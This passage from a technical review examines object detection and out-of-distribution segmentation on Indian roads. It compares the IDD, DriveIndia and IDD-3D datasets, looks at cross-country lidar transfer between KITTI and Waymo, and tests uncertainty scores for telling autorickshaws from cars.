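DatasetNinja gives counts for the more common categories, and the number of caravans can be calculated from Singh's thesis. The thesis divides the 15 categories into three groups of five and gives the number of boxes in each group. The group that includes caravans has 163,329 boxes. DatasetNinja's counts for the other four categories in that group total 163,193, which leaves about 136 caravans in 41,794 labelled images. For two pairs of other categories, the same subtraction gives only a combined count for each pair.

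| Category | Boxes in IDD | Average height in pixels | AP (Faster R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorickshaw | 32,280 | 151 | 74.1 |
| Vehicle fallback | 21,081 | 80 | 10.0 |
| Bus, for comparison | 18,745 | 293 | 74.1 |
| Animal | 6,224 | 51 | 26.4 |
| Trailer | About 3,700 together with traffic lights | – | 0.0 |
| Bicycle, for comparison | About 3,200 together with trains | – | 54.8 |
| Caravan | About 136 | – | 0.0 |

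**Autorickshaws** are no harder to detect than ordinary vehicles once they are labelled in the training data. They tie with buses for the highest AP in IDD, and Singh's Mask R-CNN scores higher on them than on any other Indian category. When a detector trained on Western data misses an autorickshaw, the missing label and unfamiliar appearance are therefore better explanations than poor visibility in most cases.

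**Animals** make up only 1.2% of all boxes, and Singh and colleagues attribute the category's low AP to the small number of examples and to unstructured road conditions. Bicycles are even rarer, but their AP is twice as high. Size probably also matters, since the average animal box is 51 pixels tall and the average person box is 112. Variety probably matters too, since one label covers many different animals, which is why Majee and colleagues left the category out of their tests.

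**Vehicle fallback** has an AP of 10 even though it has more boxes than buses do, so a shortage of examples can't explain the low score. The label covers vehicles that fit no other category and otherwise have little in common. Among the objects larger than 100 × 100 pixels, Majee and colleagues identified 221 street carts, 89 tractors, 43 excavators, 42 water tankers and 20 cranes. These 415 objects are about 2% of all the boxes. Most of the rest are probably small, since the average box is 80 pixels high.

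Splitting the label seems to help. With ten training examples per category, one of the few-shot detectors averaged 37.0 on the four kinds other than cranes. Leaving out the small objects must account for part of the improvement over 10.0.

The **caravan and trailer** categories, which lack a precise definition, are the least reliable. Varma and colleagues merged trailers into vehicle fallback at the most detailed level of their segmentation label hierarchy, because the few trailer pixels came mostly from a few drives. Majee and colleagues then dropped caravan, trailer and train from the detection categories because they considered them incorrectly labelled, but they don't say how many labels they checked or what the errors were. A follow-up, *Meta Guided Metric Learner for Overcoming Class Confusion in Few-Shot Road Object Detection* (2021), uses the same reduced list of ten categories.

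The detectors may have located caravans even though their AP for that category is zero. A perfect box around a caravan that is labelled "truck" counts as an error for "truck" and adds nothing to the score for "caravan". Readers can't tell from the published scores whether the detectors mislabelled the caravans or missed them completely.

### DriveIndia and other newer datasets

IIIT Hyderabad's *IDD117K Detection Dataset* adds 95,155 images with 1.7 million labelled objects to the original IDD detection set. The category list for the new images drops most of the doubtful categories. It includes autorickshaw and vehicle fallback, but not animal, caravan, trailer or train. The new images therefore cannot be used to measure how well a system handles animals unless someone relabels them.

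*DriveIndia* (Kumar, Reddy and Rajalakshmi, 2025) instead gives many of the unusual vehicles their own labels. Its 66,986 images come from more than 3,400 kilometres of driving in southern India on city streets, highways and rural roads, some of it in fog or rain. The 24 categories include tractor, pushcart, construction vehicle, animal, pothole and speed bump, but not caravan or trailer. The best detector tested, YOLOv8, has an mAP of 78.7 at a threshold of 0.5.

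| DriveIndia category | Boxes in the validation set | AP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 11,959 | 94.5 |
| Autorickshaw | 3,242 | 94.0 |
| Tractor | 178 | 84.3 |
| Animal | 135 | 76.9 |
| Construction vehicle | 156 | 73.5 |
| Bicycle | 80 | 64.5 |
| Pushcart | 29 | 39.1 |

Autorickshaws are again about as easy to detect as cars. Tractors, which IDD puts under vehicle fallback, score 84.3 when they have their own label. This supports the view that the fallback label scores badly because it mixes different vehicles, not because those vehicles are especially hard to recognise.

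The score for animals in DriveIndia is almost three times the score in IDD. This is surprising because DriveIndia also puts all animals under one label and has a smaller share of them (about 0.3% of the validation boxes). A varied and rare category therefore doesn't always get a low score. DriveIndia's animals may be larger or closer to the camera, and the detectors tested on it are newer.

The test may also be easier. Kumar and colleagues removed badly blurred images from the validation and test sets. They mention checks against leakage between the splits but don't describe keeping all images from one drive in the same split, as Varma and colleagues did for IDD's segmentation data. If neighbouring video frames went into different splits, a detector could score well by recognising a cow it had seen in training.

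Some figures in the DriveIndia paper are also inconsistent, such as the number of training images, which is 53,586 in one place and 54,856 in another. The scores for the rarest categories are based on very few objects, such as ten police vehicles. DriveIndia has few night scenes, so it doesn't fill that gap in IDD.

Newer datasets also divide ordinary vehicles more finely. *BMD-45* (2026), another set of Indian traffic-camera images, has 14 vehicle categories based partly on official classifications. It separates vans, minibuses, light commercial vehicles and tempo-travellers (large passenger vans), and labels the rest "unclassified". Such vehicles are hard to place in a list designed for European roads.

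### Using these labels as unknown objects

To test detection of unknown objects, researchers train a detector without one label and check whether it flags objects with that label in the test data. The test requires enough of these objects for a meaningful count, mostly correct labels, and objects that the detector could find if trained on that label.

Autorickshaws meet all three conditions, but it is doubtful whether animals meet the third. Even a detector trained on Indian animals has an AP of 26, so a system that flags few of them may be unable to make out small, distant objects. Researchers should therefore report the score of a detector trained with the label, or give separate results for large and small boxes. Otherwise, readers may mistake a failure to detect an object for a failure to recognise it as unfamiliar.

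The vehicle fallback category has plenty of bounding boxes, but some of its objects aren't clearly unknown. A water tanker is arguably a truck, so labelling it as one is reasonable, but the test counts that label as an error. The objects sorted by Majee and colleagues are a cleaner set, but there are only a few hundred of them.

IDD has too few labelled caravans to give a reliable detection rate. About a quarter of its labelled boxes are in the validation images, so those images should contain around 34 caravans, and each would change the detection rate by three percentage points. If the caravans come from only a few drives, as most of the trailers in the segmentation data do, several boxes may show the same vehicle.

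Wrong labels do more damage than small samples because they can give the worse system a higher score. Suppose the annotators labelled an ordinary van as a caravan. A detector that classifies it as a car, which is a sensible option from its list, is marked as missing an unknown object, while one that flags the van as unknown is marked correct. These doubts apply to the caravans in IDD, not to those in Cityscapes, which serve as unknown objects in some of the experiments discussed later.

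## Lidar detectors moved between countries

A lidar outputs a point cloud, a list of the points where its laser pulses hit something. A lidar detector turns these points into three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, heading, length, width and height.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses PointPillars, a typical lidar detector design. PointPillars divides the ground into a grid and summarises the points above each cell as a short list of numbers, producing an overhead map of the scene. A convolutional network processes this map much like an image. As in Faster R-CNN, the network adjusts a few preset boxes, called anchors, at each location.

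A detector of this kind learns the typical size of a car in two ways. Engineers usually set the anchor close to the mean object size in the training data, as Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*. The lidar pulses also hit only the sides of a car that face the scanner, so the detector has to estimate the car's full size from the cars it was trained on.

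### Detectors exchanged between Germany and the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of a change in typical size in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. They trained the detector PointRCNN separately on five datasets and tested each copy on all five. KITTI comes from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany. Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo come from American cities, and nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore.

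They converted all the data to KITTI's format and scored only cars, with a 3D IoU threshold of 0.7. The table gives the AP for cars up to 70 metres away, leaving out the most heavily hidden ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | AP | AP with true box sizes | AP after size correction | Home score of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Argoverse | 22.2 | 49.3 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 8.8 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
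| KITTI | Lyft | 34.2 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
| KITTI | Waymo | 12.6 | 59.1 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Argoverse | KITTI | 33.3 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 66.7 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 10.1 | 45.7 | 30.8 | 66.7 |
| Lyft | KITTI | 33.9 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 12.6 | 60.7 | 49.7 | 66.7 |

Detectors lose about 55 points when moved from KITTI to Waymo or from Waymo to KITTI. The KITTI detector does just as badly on fully visible Waymo cars within 30 metres, scoring 11.9 compared with 85.3 on KITTI, so distance and occlusion don't explain the drop.

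In most of these failures, the detector finds the car but draws a poorly fitting box around it. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold below 0.4 on KITTI, a German dataset, the detectors trained on the other four datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

### How a wrong box size turns a found car into a miss

The average car box is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, and 4.80 long, 2.11 wide and 1.79 high in Waymo. If the KITTI detector draws an average KITTI box entirely inside the true box of an average Waymo car, the IoU is the smaller volume divided by the larger.

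If only the length were wrong, the IoU would be 3.89 / 4.80, or 0.81, and the box would pass. The width error multiplies this by 1.62 / 2.11, which gives 0.62, and the height error lowers it to 0.53, so the evaluation counts the box as a false alarm and the car as missed. For a Ford pickup 5.3 metres long, the length error alone lowers the IoU to 0.73.

A box like this may still be good enough for braking. If its near end is in the right place, the distance to the car is correct and only the hidden end is wrong. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) therefore proposes scoring detectors on the surfaces nearer to the sensor. The losses in the table reflect less accurate boxes, but they overstate how many cars the detectors missed entirely.

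### Correcting for size

To see how much of the loss comes from size, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions and left the centre and heading of the box unchanged. Average AP over the eight transfers rose from 21 to 49, which recovers three quarters of the gap to the average home score of 58. This somewhat overstates the effect of size, because the home detectors had to estimate sizes themselves. With true sizes, the KITTI detector even scores higher on Argoverse than the home detector.

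The true sizes of individual cars aren't available on a real road, but the average size of a country's cars is easy to find. Wang and colleagues' practical correction, statistical normalisation, uses only this average. It adds the difference between the target and source countries' average car sizes to every car box in the source data, scales the points inside to match, and trains the detector further on the altered scenes. This raised the average AP to 42, recovering a little over half of the drop from the home score.

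Adding the same difference to the detector's predicted boxes works much worse. When a detector trained on Waymo was tested on KITTI, this lowered AP from 12.6 to 4.1. The predicted boxes were already partway to the German sizes, so adding the full difference overcorrected them.

Sales figures suggest that most of the size difference is real. The average car sold in the United States was 0.75 metres longer and 0.26 metres taller than the average car sold in Germany. In the datasets, the differences were 0.78 and 0.20 metres. Correcting for car size with the sales figures worked only slightly worse than using the datasets' own averages.

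The widths fit less well, with a gap of 0.14 metres in the sales figures and 0.37 in the datasets. This may be partly because Waymo labels every kind of vehicle as a car, so trucks and buses raise its averages. The change from KITTI to Waymo is therefore partly a change in what counts as a car. That can't be the main difference, since Argoverse, nuScenes and Lyft label most large vehicles separately and their cars still average 4.5 to 4.7 metres in length.

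### Separating the country from the sensor

The datasets also use different scanners. KITTI has one with 64 beams, each of which traces one line of points. nuScenes has one 32-beam scanner, Argoverse stacks two 32-beam scanners, and Waymo combines five scanners. A car in Waymo has about ten times as many points on it as a car in nuScenes.

Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo were all recorded in the United States but with different sensors, so they allow a rough check of how much loss occurs without a change of country. In Wang and colleagues' results, detectors lose 17 points on average when moved among these three datasets, and 38 when moved between them and KITTI, which was recorded in Germany. Sensors and other differences within the United States could thus explain a little under half of the loss between countries. KITTI's smaller training set isn't the main reason for the rest, since detectors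 moved to KITTI lose as much as detectors moved from it. Size correction also helped less among the American datasets, as one would expect if car size differs mainly between countries.

Simulation can change the lidar while keeping everything else the same. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulates the same scenes as six different lidars would record them. The detector CenterPoint, trained on the 64-beam version, scored as follows.

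| Simulated scanner | mAP of the 64-beam detector | Home score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0 |
| 40 beams | 76.9 | 77.2 | 0 |
| 32 beams | 41.9 | 56.9 | 15 |
| 16 beams | 27.7 | 47.6 | 20 |

Using the 40-beam scanner barely reduces detection performance because its beams leave at angles similar to those of the 64-beam scanner. The vertical layout of the beams evidently matters more than their number.

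Size correction had no effect here because the cars are identical. Deleting scan lines from the training data to imitate the target scanner raised another detector, PV-RCNN, from 39.9 to 52.3 on 32 beams, close to its home score of 53.5.

Eskandar and colleagues found the same division in real data. They took a detector called SECOND, trained on Waymo, and changed only its anchor size at test time. Its AP for cars rose from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI. On nuScenes, where the cars are close to Waymo's in size but the scanner has half as many beams, it rose only from 18.7 to 21.3.

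The anchor was chosen using labels from the target data, so 66.8 is the score recoverable with those labels, and a detector new to Germany would not reach it without them. The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target cars were larger, so matching the average car size does not fully explain the improvement.

nuScenes allows the opposite control, a new country with the same sensors. *LiOn-XA* (2024) splits the dataset into American and Singaporean scans, which also changes the side of the road people drive on. On the same kind of split, *UniDA3D* (2022) reports an mIoU of 63.2 for a lidar segmentation network trained only on the American part and 58.8 for its camera counterpart. Calculating how much each score dropped because of the change of country would require the scores of networks trained in Singapore.

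Some of the differences between datasets come only from how they define coordinates. According to *GBlobs* (2025), Waymo measures height from the road, while KITTI and nuScenes measure it from the sensor's mounting position. A detector that has learned to rely on car roofs being at a certain height will then fail on a dataset with the other convention, even if the roads and lasers are the same.

### Lidar on Indian roads

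*IDD-3D* is the lidar counterpart of the Indian camera datasets. It contains 150 ten-second sequences, selected by hand from daytime drives through Hyderabad with six cameras and an Ouster OS1 lidar. The sequences have 15,500 labelled frames with 223,000 boxes in 17 categories, ten of which are used for training.

The Hyderabad traffic is dense and stands out for how close the road users are. Within about 25 metres of the car, the scenes are more crowded than those in nuScenes, and some frames contain 50 to 60 objects or more. Vehicles this close together block the laser's view of whatever is behind them. The paper also claims that the dataset has the highest average number of boxes per frame, but the figures in its comparison table work out to about 14, against 35 for nuScenes and 52 for Waymo.

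The table shows AP within 30 metres for some of the categories. Its IoU thresholds (0.5 for vehicles, 0.4 for riders and 0.3 for pedestrians) are lower than Wang and colleagues', so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

| Category | CenterPoint | CenterPoint, pretrained on nuScenes | SECOND | SECOND, pretrained on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 65.3 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| "TourCar" | 76.9 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
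| Bus | 59.1 | 78.5 | 59.1 | 49.7 |
| Van | 9.6 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Motorcycle with rider | 59.3 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| Pedestrian | 28.6 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| **Mean of all ten categories** | **50.0** | **52.0** | **44.3** | **44.9** |

*IDD-3D* doesn't define its "TourCar" label, but it probably means autorickshaws, which the paper lists among the objects it covers and which fit none of the other nine labels. If so, autorickshaws are as easy to detect with lidar as with cameras, provided they are labeled in the training data.

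Pretraining on Western data improved the detectors very little. Buses account for nearly all of CenterPoint's two-point gain, and its score for pedestrians fell. SECOND's gain of 0.6 points comes entirely from vans, while its score for buses fell by nine points. With the categories merged into vehicles, riders and pedestrians, pretraining lowered CenterPoint's mean score from 56.4 to 55.8. Changes this uneven could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

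All of these detectors were trained on Indian data, so their scores don't measure how much worse a detector trained only on Western data would perform in Hyderabad. The closest evidence is the poor segmentation of the Bhopal scans mentioned earlier.

The newest work on Indian lidar doesn't provide one either. Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari (*Eyes All Around*, 2026) recorded 5,200 frames of Indian city traffic with an Ouster OS0, a 360-degree lidar. Their detector processes each scan in three overlapping sectors, and its features rotate predictably with the scene, so a car's direction matters less. They based the detector's anchor sizes on the sizes of Indian road users.

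At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the detector has a 3D AP of 90.5 for cars, 76.3 for buses, 68.1 for motorcyclists and 61.0 for pedestrians. The car and pedestrian scores are far above those in *IDD-3D*, even though the threshold is stricter and each frame contains about as many objects. These results suggest that a detector with local training data and local box sizes can do well in unstructured traffic.

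It is hard to tell whether the high scores reflect the scanner, the choice of scenes or the method, because the data are private and Darshan and colleagues ran no other detector on them. Autorickshaws appear in the recordings but have no label among the six categories.

### Lidar compared with cameras

A lidar emits its own light, so shadow, dusk and the colour of a bus affect it much less than they affect a camera. Those factors were among the likely causes of the performance losses of camera-based models between Germany and India.

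Bad weather still affects lidar. In Eskandar and colleagues' tests, PV-RCNN trained on Waymo had a pedestrian AP of 67.7 on Waymo's own scans and 22.2 on rainy scans from Kirkland, Washington. Detectors trained on the rainy scans did no better on them, and often did worse. As with the night images in BDD100K, the difficulty is mostly in the input itself, and training on similar data doesn't help.

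Lidar tolerates changes in light better than cameras do, but it is more sensitive to changes in hardware. *3DLabelProp* (2025) describes sensor shift as far more pronounced for lidar than for cameras. Car size also matters more for lidar detectors because they predict three-dimensional boxes, which requires estimating the hidden end of a car. A camera system that predicts such boxes has to do this too, while one that draws flat boxes on the image doesn't.

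Lidar doesn't help a detector recognise categories missing from its training data. Size correction can't help with autorickshaws, because the source data contain none. In *GBlobs*, a KITTI-trained detector confidently drew a box around an aerial work platform, a vehicle unlike anything in its training data. That mistake is useful if the car only has to avoid the obstacle. Huang and colleagues show a more troublesome one, in which PointPillars labelled a roadside bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86.

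## Telling autorickshaws from cars by the network's own uncertainty

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes has to assign every pixel of an autorickshaw to one of 19 classes, all of them wrong. But it may spread the probability over several classes, such as car, truck and bus. If so, a program can turn that spread into an OOD score and mark the pixels as unknown, even though the training data contained no autorickshaws.

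In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Angus, Czarnecki and Salay tested whether this works on Indian roads. They compared seven scores, each computed for every pixel. Four come from research on classifying whole images, and three are general measures of a network's uncertainty. The two networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+, were trained only on Cityscapes, where they reach an mIoU of 67 and 79. If a group of pixels on the road has a high score, the car could slow down or hand control to a safety driver.

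### Why only cars and autorickshaws count

Angus and colleagues decided against the obvious test, which would treat autorickshaws in IDD as OOD and everything else in the images as ID. They had averaged the entropy score (explained below) over each category and found that familiar categories tended to score higher in IDD than in Cityscapes. They attribute this to differences in buildings and road infrastructure.

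An Indian building with a high score would count as a false alarm, because the network has a label for buildings. If the test instead treated all of IDD as OOD, the same building would count as a success. The result would depend largely on the scenery in both cases.

Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects*, also count objects from a known category as OOD if they look decisively different from the training examples. To measure semantic shift alone, Angus and colleagues instead counted car pixels as ID and autorickshaw pixels as OOD, and ignored the rest. Both vehicles appear on the same streets in the same dust and light, so a score that only rises in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't help tell them apart.

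Angus and colleagues weakened this control by mixing the IDD images with Cityscapes' evaluation images. The ID pixels therefore apparently include German cars, which are easier to separate from autorickshaws because the scenery differs too. The AUROC for the mixed set is an average of the AUROCs for German and Indian cars, weighted by each group's share of the car pixels. If half of the car pixels were German, and a score had an AUROC of 0.9 against German cars and 0.6 against Indian ones, the combined AUROC would be 0.75. The paper doesn't give a separate result for Indian cars.

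Restricting the comparison to cars and autorickshaws also leaves out most false alarms. All the scores tend to be high along the boundaries between categories, and they can be high in shade and at the far end of a road. A system on a real road has no mask limiting it to those two categories.

For comparison, Angus and colleagues used SUN, a collection of photographs of 908 kinds of scene, including forests and conference rooms. They treated labels that SUN shares with Cityscapes as ID, excluded ambiguous ones such as "wall", and treated all others, such as "vase", as OOD. They also tested images of random noise.

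### Five ways to score a pixel

**Maximum softmax** is the simple score mentioned earlier, based on the largest softmax probability p_k:

score = 1 − max p_k

**ODIN** divides the network's raw scores z_k, also called logits, by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all categories j)

The score is again one minus the largest probability. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. The original ODIN also alters the image slightly to raise the top probability, and this change tends to have more effect on familiar inputs. Angus and colleagues left this step out because setting its strength requires OOD examples.

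**Entropy** takes all the probabilities into account:

H(p) = − (sum of p_k ln p_k over all categories k)

It is zero when one category has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln 19 or about 2.94 nats, when all 19 categories are equally likely. (The nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms.)

**Mutual information** measures how much the output changes when parts of the network are missing. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units. Engineers normally use it only during training, but here it stays on while the network processes the same test image several times. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

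MI = H(mean of p over the runs) − (mean of H(p) over the runs)

Suppose every run gives a blurred vehicle a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a truck. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69 nats, so their difference, the mutual information, is zero. The vehicle is ambiguous, but the runs make the same prediction. If half the runs instead give 100% for car and the other half 100% for truck, the average prediction is the same, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. Such disagreement between runs is supposed to indicate that the training data didn't determine how to classify the vehicle.

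**Mahalanobis distance** uses the features in the layer before the output, not the probabilities. For each category c, it measures how far a pixel's feature vector f lies from the average μ_c of that category's training pixels, in units of their usual variation:

M_c = √( (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c) )

Σ_c is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. If cars average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a pixel with value 16 is three standard deviations away. The OOD score depends on the distance to the nearest category. Angus and colleagues calculated a separate average for each position in the image, so a car at a position where cars rarely appear in the German images can also get a higher score.

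One of the other two scores is the sum of the variances across dropout runs, and the other is a "confidence" value from an extra output branch trained for this purpose.

### Logits of 4, 2 and 0

Suppose a network has only three categories, and an autorickshaw pixel has logits of 4 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for person. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The maximum softmax score, which is one minus the largest probability, is therefore 0.13. The entropy is 0.12 + 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.44 nats, well below the maximum of 1.10 for three categories.

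One would expect these numbers for a car seen fairly clearly. Many cars that are partly hidden or in shadow will have less certain outputs, so an uncertainty threshold low enough to flag this autorickshaw would flag those cars too.

At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls to about 0.67. The network now classifies the autorickshaw as a car with less confidence, but the same happens to a real car with the same logits. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so rescaling helps only if it moves autorickshaws below cars they previously scored above.

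It can do this when the remaining probability is distributed differently. For example, a car that resembles a truck but not a person might have logits of 4, 3 and −4, while an autorickshaw might have logits of 4, 2 and 2.

| | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car (4, 3, −4) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Autorickshaw (4, 2, 2) | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Without rescaling, the car has the lower top probability, so it looks less familiar than the autorickshaw. At a temperature of 2, the autorickshaw has the lower top probability, which is the correct order. At low temperatures, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the highest logit and the second-highest, while at high temperatures it depends on the gaps between the highest logit and all the others. Whether a low or high temperature separates the two groups better has to be tested, and a temperature that corrects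 the order of one pair can reverse another.

That is why ODIN needs examples of OOD objects in advance. Angus and colleagues chose its temperature from ten values between 1 and 1,000 using held-out OOD images. At a temperature of 1, their version of ODIN is identical to maximum softmax, so it should do at least as well as maximum softmax whenever the tuning images resemble the test images. Its lead over maximum softmax therefore does not come from a fair comparison.

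### Results by network and dataset

Angus and colleagues published the OOD results as bar charts without exact values, but they describe the rankings.

| Network and dataset | Ranking |
|---|---|
| PSPNet on SUN | Mahalanobis best, then ODIN, then maximum softmax |
| PSPNet on IDD | ODIN ahead of maximum softmax, with Mahalanobis behind both |
| DeepLabV3+ on IDD | Mutual information best, then ODIN |

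Mahalanobis distance drops from first to last of the three when the test changes from SUN to IDD. One possible reason is that Indian cars also lie far from the average German car in the network's features, so the distance would measure differences in appearance that Indian cars and autorickshaws share. Angus and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also couldn't run the method on DeepLabV3+ because it needed too much memory.

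Mutual information depends even more on the network. It is among the worst scores on PSPNet but the best on DeepLabV3+ for autorickshaws. In one example image, both networks assign different parts of an autorickshaw to different categories, and most of the vehicle has a high score. But the cars around it have much higher scores with PSPNet than with DeepLabV3+. DeepLabV3+, the better network, apparently makes autorickshaws easier to distinguish because it is more certain about cars.

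However, adding the dropout layers lowered DeepLabV3+'s mIoU on Cityscapes from 79.3 to 72.5, while PSPNet lost only about one point. The system also has to process each image several times.

The ranking on DeepLabV3+ also depends on the metric. Mutual information ranks first on AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve and MaxIoU, but not on false positive rate. Angus and colleagues proposed MaxIoU, which measures the largest overlap between the flagged pixels and the true OOD pixels across all thresholds. It penalises false alarms more than AUROC does.

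MaxIoU values on IDD and SUN aren't directly comparable, because the IDD test has about 7.5 ID pixels for every OOD pixel and the SUN test has three. Flagging every pixel as OOD gives an IoU of 1 / 8.5, or 0.12, on IDD and 0.25 on SUN.

All the scores did much worse than in their original tests on whole images, where the published values are about 0.95 or higher. Angus and colleagues suggest that shadows, partly hidden objects and distant objects disturb single pixels but wouldn't change the result for a whole image. The earlier tests were probably easier too. Maag and colleagues say the usual test is to separate images from entirely different sources, such as handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. An autorickshaw and a car on the same street have far more in common.

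The abstract of Angus's (2019) master's thesis, *Towards Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, reports that the ranking carries over from whole images to pixels, while the paper reports that it doesn't. The thesis abstract mentions only one new dataset. If that is SUN, both reports can be correct, because the ranking of maximum softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis with PSPNet matches the whole-image ranking on SUN but not on the autorickshaw test.

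### Autorickshaws that pass as cars

In another example from the paper, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ both label an autorickshaw as a car, and the autorickshaw's entropy is about the same as that of the real cars in the image. Any entropy threshold that flagged this autorickshaw would also flag cars.

If an autorickshaw and a car produce the same logits, they get the same value from any score computed only from the logits, including maximum softmax, ODIN and entropy. Mutual information and Mahalanobis distance use more than the logits, so they could in principle differ. But training on Cityscapes only requires features that distinguish its 19 categories, so a network can discard whatever separates autorickshaws from cars without losing accuracy on German images.

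Angus and colleagues don't report how many autorickshaws the networks label entirely as cars, so the example shows that such errors occur but not how common they are. Overconfidence is also a known problem in other segmentation networks. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which introduced a widely used benchmark for unknown objects, notes that these networks tend to be overconfident even on objects they have never encountered, and that this prevents uncertainty from revealing such objects.

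The danger of such an error depends on which wrong label the network assigns. In one of the SUN photographs, PSPNet labels the water on a flooded road as road, with a low OOD score, which is worse than labelling an autorickshaw as a car. *Fishyscapes* (2019), another benchmark, includes an example of a network labelling a dog as road with high confidence. In both cases, neither the label nor the score would make the vehicle stop.

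A wrong label doesn't always have a low confidence score. In the paper's opening example it does. PSPNet or DeepLabV3+ labels two storage crates on a street almost entirely as road, but maximum softmax clearly highlights them. A planner could use uncertainty scores to catch errors like this, as long as it had another safeguard for wrong labels with high confidence.

Angus and colleagues tried using standard image filters to remove the false alarms along category boundaries from the score map, but this improved the results by only about 0.001.

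### Better scores on other unknown objects

Later methods do far better than maximum softmax on the standard benchmarks, but many of them use a network that has also seen unfamiliar objects. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out of Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) trains a Cityscapes network to produce high entropy on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, after removing those with objects that Cityscapes labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cuts objects out of COCO images and pastes them into German street scenes for training.

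Another change is to assess regions instead of isolated pixels. Networks such as Mask2Former predict a set of masks, each covering a region and labelled with a category. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", treats a region as unknown if no mask for a known category covers it. This makes it easier to flag a whole object.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) illustrates the progress. Maximum softmax and Mahalanobis distance have F1 scores below 15 out of 100 on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*'s set of varied unknown objects, and below 12 on its set of road obstacles. F1 here measures how well a method finds whole objects without false alarms. Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based method from 2023, scores 69.8 on the obstacles. The paper's own method, which adds a model trained on images and text, has an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 2.3% on *Fishyscapes*' Static set.

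These figures are weak evidence about autorickshaws. The Static set consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted into them, and Angus and colleagues criticise the objects' wrong sizes and hard edges. Mohan, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, scale pasted objects by distance and blend their colours to reduce this problem, but their objects are things like cats, desks and surfboards.

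The real images, too, mostly show other kinds of object. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) collected 60 photographs from the internet of animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment on or near roads. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has 100 images with varied objects and 412 with mostly small obstacles. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the makers of the obstacle set placed the objects on the road themselves. Maag and colleagues did the same with bags, umbrellas, balls and toys. A bag on empty asphalt differs from its surroundings much more than an autorickshaw does from the cars next to it.

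These test sets are still standard. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares methods on five of them, none of them from IDD. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) does test Cityscapes-trained networks on IDD, but it ignores all objects outside the 19 Cityscapes categories, except in one additional experiment on label shift.

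### Unknown objects on Indian roads

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest modern counterpart to the 2019 experiment, a benchmark called ISSU built from IDD and related Indian data. Its main test set has 980 images with unknown objects, such as animals, tyres, construction material, barricades and deep potholes, on the road or within two metres of it. Laskar and colleagues trained the same methods on Cityscapes and on 3,436 Indian images without such objects, a set close in size to Cityscapes' training set.

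The table gives results over the whole labelled scene. Unknown pixels are the positive class for both AP and FPR95. RbA, EAM and UNO are mask-based methods, and the versions shown here were trained with additional outlier images. PixOOD scores each pixel individually, using features from a large pretrained model.

| Method | AP, trained in India | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained in India | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
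|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 20.3 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 73.7 |
| RbA | 79.1 | 56.4 | 3.9 | 80.7 |
| EAM | 76.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 | 95.4 |
| UNO | 71.4 | 55.5 | 3.0 | 92.9 |

Trained on German data, UNO catches 79% of the unknown pixels while wrongly flagging 5% of the known ones. To catch 95%, it must flag almost the entire image. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* shows that the curves for RbA and UNO flatten at about 80%, because the remaining unknown objects score as low as familiar surfaces. Neither method uses plain softmax uncertainty, but both still mistake some unknown objects for known ones.

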